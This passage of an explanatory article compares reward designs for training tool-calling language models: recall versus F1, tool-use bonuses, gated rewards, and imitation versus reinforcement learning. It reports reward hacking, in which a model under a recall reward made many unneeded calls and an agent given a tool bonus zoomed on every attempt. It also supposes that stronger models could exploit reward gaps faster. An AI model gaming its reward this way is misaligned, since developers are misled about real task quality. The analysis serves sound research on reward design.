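Precision is the share of the model's calls that were needed, and F1 combines precision and recall. A model that made only the three needed calls would also have a recall of 1, so a recall reward can't distinguish it from the model that made unneeded calls as well. F1 is 1 for the model that made only the needed calls and 0.29 for the other.

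F1 still allows some guessing. Suppose the model has made two of the three needed calls and is unsure about the third. If it stops, its F1 is 0.8. If it tries another call, its F1 will be 1 if the call is right and 0.67 if it is wrong. Trying is worthwhile when the chance of being right exceeds 40%, because

p + 0.67(1 − p) > 0.8 when p > 0.4.

With recall as the reward, a wrong guess costs nothing, so the model should try every call it can think of.

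When Dariani and colleagues switched to an F1 reward, the model averaged 3.06 calls and always finished. Its recall of the right tools fell from 98% to 90%, while precision rose from 20% to 94%. The loophole was easy to close, and easy to find because anyone who read a few transcripts would have noticed 18 calls. A loophole that led to one unnecessary call per question might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

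Rewarding only tool calls may make the final answers worse. The researchers also trained models by imitation first and then with the F1 reward. For Llama-3.1-8B, the second stage raised the F1 for tool choice from 94.8% to 95.9%, but the share of final answers that an LLM judge accepted fell from 69.5% to 64.0%. That drop of 11 answers out of 200 could be chance, and two Qwen models improved on both measures. But the reward depended only on the calls, and according to the multitask argument, unrewarded work may suffer. Imitation alone also produced better answers than reinforcement learning alone with all three models, probably because the training examples ended in complete, well-written answers.

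Dariani and colleagues tried scoring the answer as well as the tool calls, giving credit when the answer contained the exact values that the tools should have returned. Only 57% of the numbers matched exactly, although 92% were within 1%, so a model that rounded 217.06 to 217.1 lost credit for a good answer. This made training less stable. A check that allowed for rounding might have worked better.

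### Paying models to use tools

Some developers worry about the opposite problem, that a model will ignore a useful tool. *Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) studied an agent that answers questions about the positions of objects in photographs and can zoom in on parts of the image. When the reward depended only on the answer, the share of attempts that used the zoom fell from about 20% to 2%. The researchers then added a bonus for when the agent used the zoom and answered correctly.

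| Training | Final use of the zoom | Accuracy | Accuracy on a second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 2% | 59.2% | 76.7% |
| Answer plus tool bonus | 100% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
| Answer plus encouragement to vary responses | 3% | 62.9% | 78.8% |

With the bonus, the agent always zoomed in, and its accuracy rose by 0.7 points. On the second benchmark, it scored below the 77.6% it had reached before training. It zoomed in about three times as often as the agent without a bonus, but its views of each image overlapped just as much, so it was mostly looking at the same places again. The result was similar in a test with medical images and a wider set of tools, where accuracy was 47.2% with the bonus and 46.3% without it.

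Training with the zoom tool helped, since an agent trained without it reached only 58.1%. Kim and colleagues conclude that early experience with the tool helps the model learn even if the model later stops using it, and that varied practice matters more than frequent use. The best agent hardly zoomed by the end, so a company that measured progress by tool use would have judged it a failure.

Limiting the bonus to correct answers is only a partial safeguard, because using the tool can still earn a higher average reward when it makes the model less accurate. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time without the tool, and a correct answer earns 1, or 1.1 with the tool. Using the tool then earns more on average if the model is right more than about 54.5% of the time with it (0.6/1.1). The reward therefore favours the tool even when it makes the model wrong in 5 more cases out of 100.

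Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, tested a bonus of this size on two models. One had never trained with the zoom tool, and the bonus made it zoom much more. This increased both the number of questions it got right because of zooming and the number it got wrong because of zooming. The other model already knew how to use the tool and changed little.

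Ma and colleagues' main runs had no bonus, and over 70% of the change in accuracy was still present when they took the tool away, so the models had mostly become better at looking at pictures. The researchers also read cases that one model still got wrong. In 82 of 100 failures where it didn't zoom, it should have. In 99 failures where it did zoom, it chose the wrong area 52 times and answered incorrectly with the evidence in view another 37 times. More frequent calls would address only the failures to zoom.

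### No credit for the wrong tool

ToolRL's formula also gives too much credit for calling the wrong tool with the right arguments. Suppose the assistant should look up a customer's flight booking, with the booking number as the only argument, but cancels the booking instead. It gets no points for the tool name, but 2 of the 3 possible points for the argument's name and value. The correctness term is then 6 × 2/3 − 3 = 1, and the format term adds 1, for a total reward of 2 out of 4.

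*MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, September 2026), from the phone maker Honor, proposes a gated reward, in which each part counts only if the earlier parts are right. The agent gets 0.4 for the right tool, another 0.3 if all the argument names match, and another 0.3 if the values match too. There is also a small term for format. The mistaken cancellation gets 0 for its call, and the search for the wrong date gets 0.7.

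The researchers compared this reward with the others on Qwen2.5-7B, using ToolRL's training data. They also tested a schedule that selects examples near the model's current ability and some harder ones. API-Bank is another set of tool-use tests.

| Reward | API-Bank, all examples | API-Bank, selected examples | BFCL, all examples | BFCL, selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 60.5% | 64.8% | 53.9% | 57.4% |
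| ToolRL's partial credit | 64.3% | 65.3% | 57.7% | 60.1% |
| Gated | 66.7% | 72.2% | 59.6% | 62.9% |

Partial credit beat the all-or-nothing reward in every column, which supports Qian and colleagues against Zhang and colleagues, at least for this model and data. The gated reward did best throughout, but with all the examples its lead over ToolRL's reward was only about 2 points, which could be chance. Its lead of nearly 7 points on API-Bank appeared only with the selected examples. When the researchers started the schedule with random difficulty estimates instead of measured ones, the gated score fell from 72.2% to 65.8%. The score was much less sensitive to the reward's weights, since every weighting they tried scored at least 69.3%.

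The gated reward also has no penalty for extra calls, the loophole that led to 18 calls in the chemistry experiment. There is no sign that the model exploited it. When no tool was suitable, the model recognised this 80.4% of the time, more often than models trained from the same base with rival methods. Each example covered a single step, which may have left less room for long strings of calls. A company that used this reward for whole conversations should add a penalty. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) uses one based on how the number of calls compares with the number in the reference, and gives full marks for making no call when none is needed.

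### Copying correct calls instead

A company that has reference calls could train the model to imitate those calls instead of using rewards. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026), a study from the business phone software company Dialpad, compared the two approaches on six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. It used three sets of training data and a reward that gave partial credit for format, tool name and arguments.

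Imitation gave the best results in 15 of 18 comparisons where the test resembled the training data. Reinforcement learning did better slightly more often on unfamiliar data, but its average advantage was under 1 point, and it used much more computing power per example. Reinforcement learning on one dataset also lowered the largest model's score on another to 57.0%, from 78.3% with no training.

This conflicts with ToolRL, where reinforcement learning beat imitation by a wide margin on most models. ToolRL's weak imitation training may explain part of the difference. Imitating the 4,000 examples lowered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen's BFCL score from 42.0% to 36.5%. Laskar and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, and when they trained all of one model's parameters instead, it did worse on all three datasets. For single calls with known answers, careful imitation is a sensible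 first step. The main reason to reward finished tasks instead is that imitation can't teach an agent a better method than the one in its examples.

### No live customers

None of these experiments measured whether live users were better served. Most only used code to compare the model's calls with a reference. In MUA-RL, language models played the customers in both training and testing, so the assistant's mistakes had no consequences for real customers. The LLM judge's verdicts on the chemistry answers come closest to measuring what a user receives, and for one of three models they got worse as the tool scores improved.

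A gain of 5 points on BFCL could therefore mean fewer repeat calls and payment disputes, or it could make no difference that customers would notice, depending on which errors disappear. The benchmarks score every corrected call the same, even though customers benefit a great deal when an assistant stops cancelling the wrong bookings and may not benefit at all when it stops leaving out an optional argument.

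The models were also small by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model might already get nearly all the tool calls right and so gain less from this training. It might also find gaps in what the reward measured more quickly.
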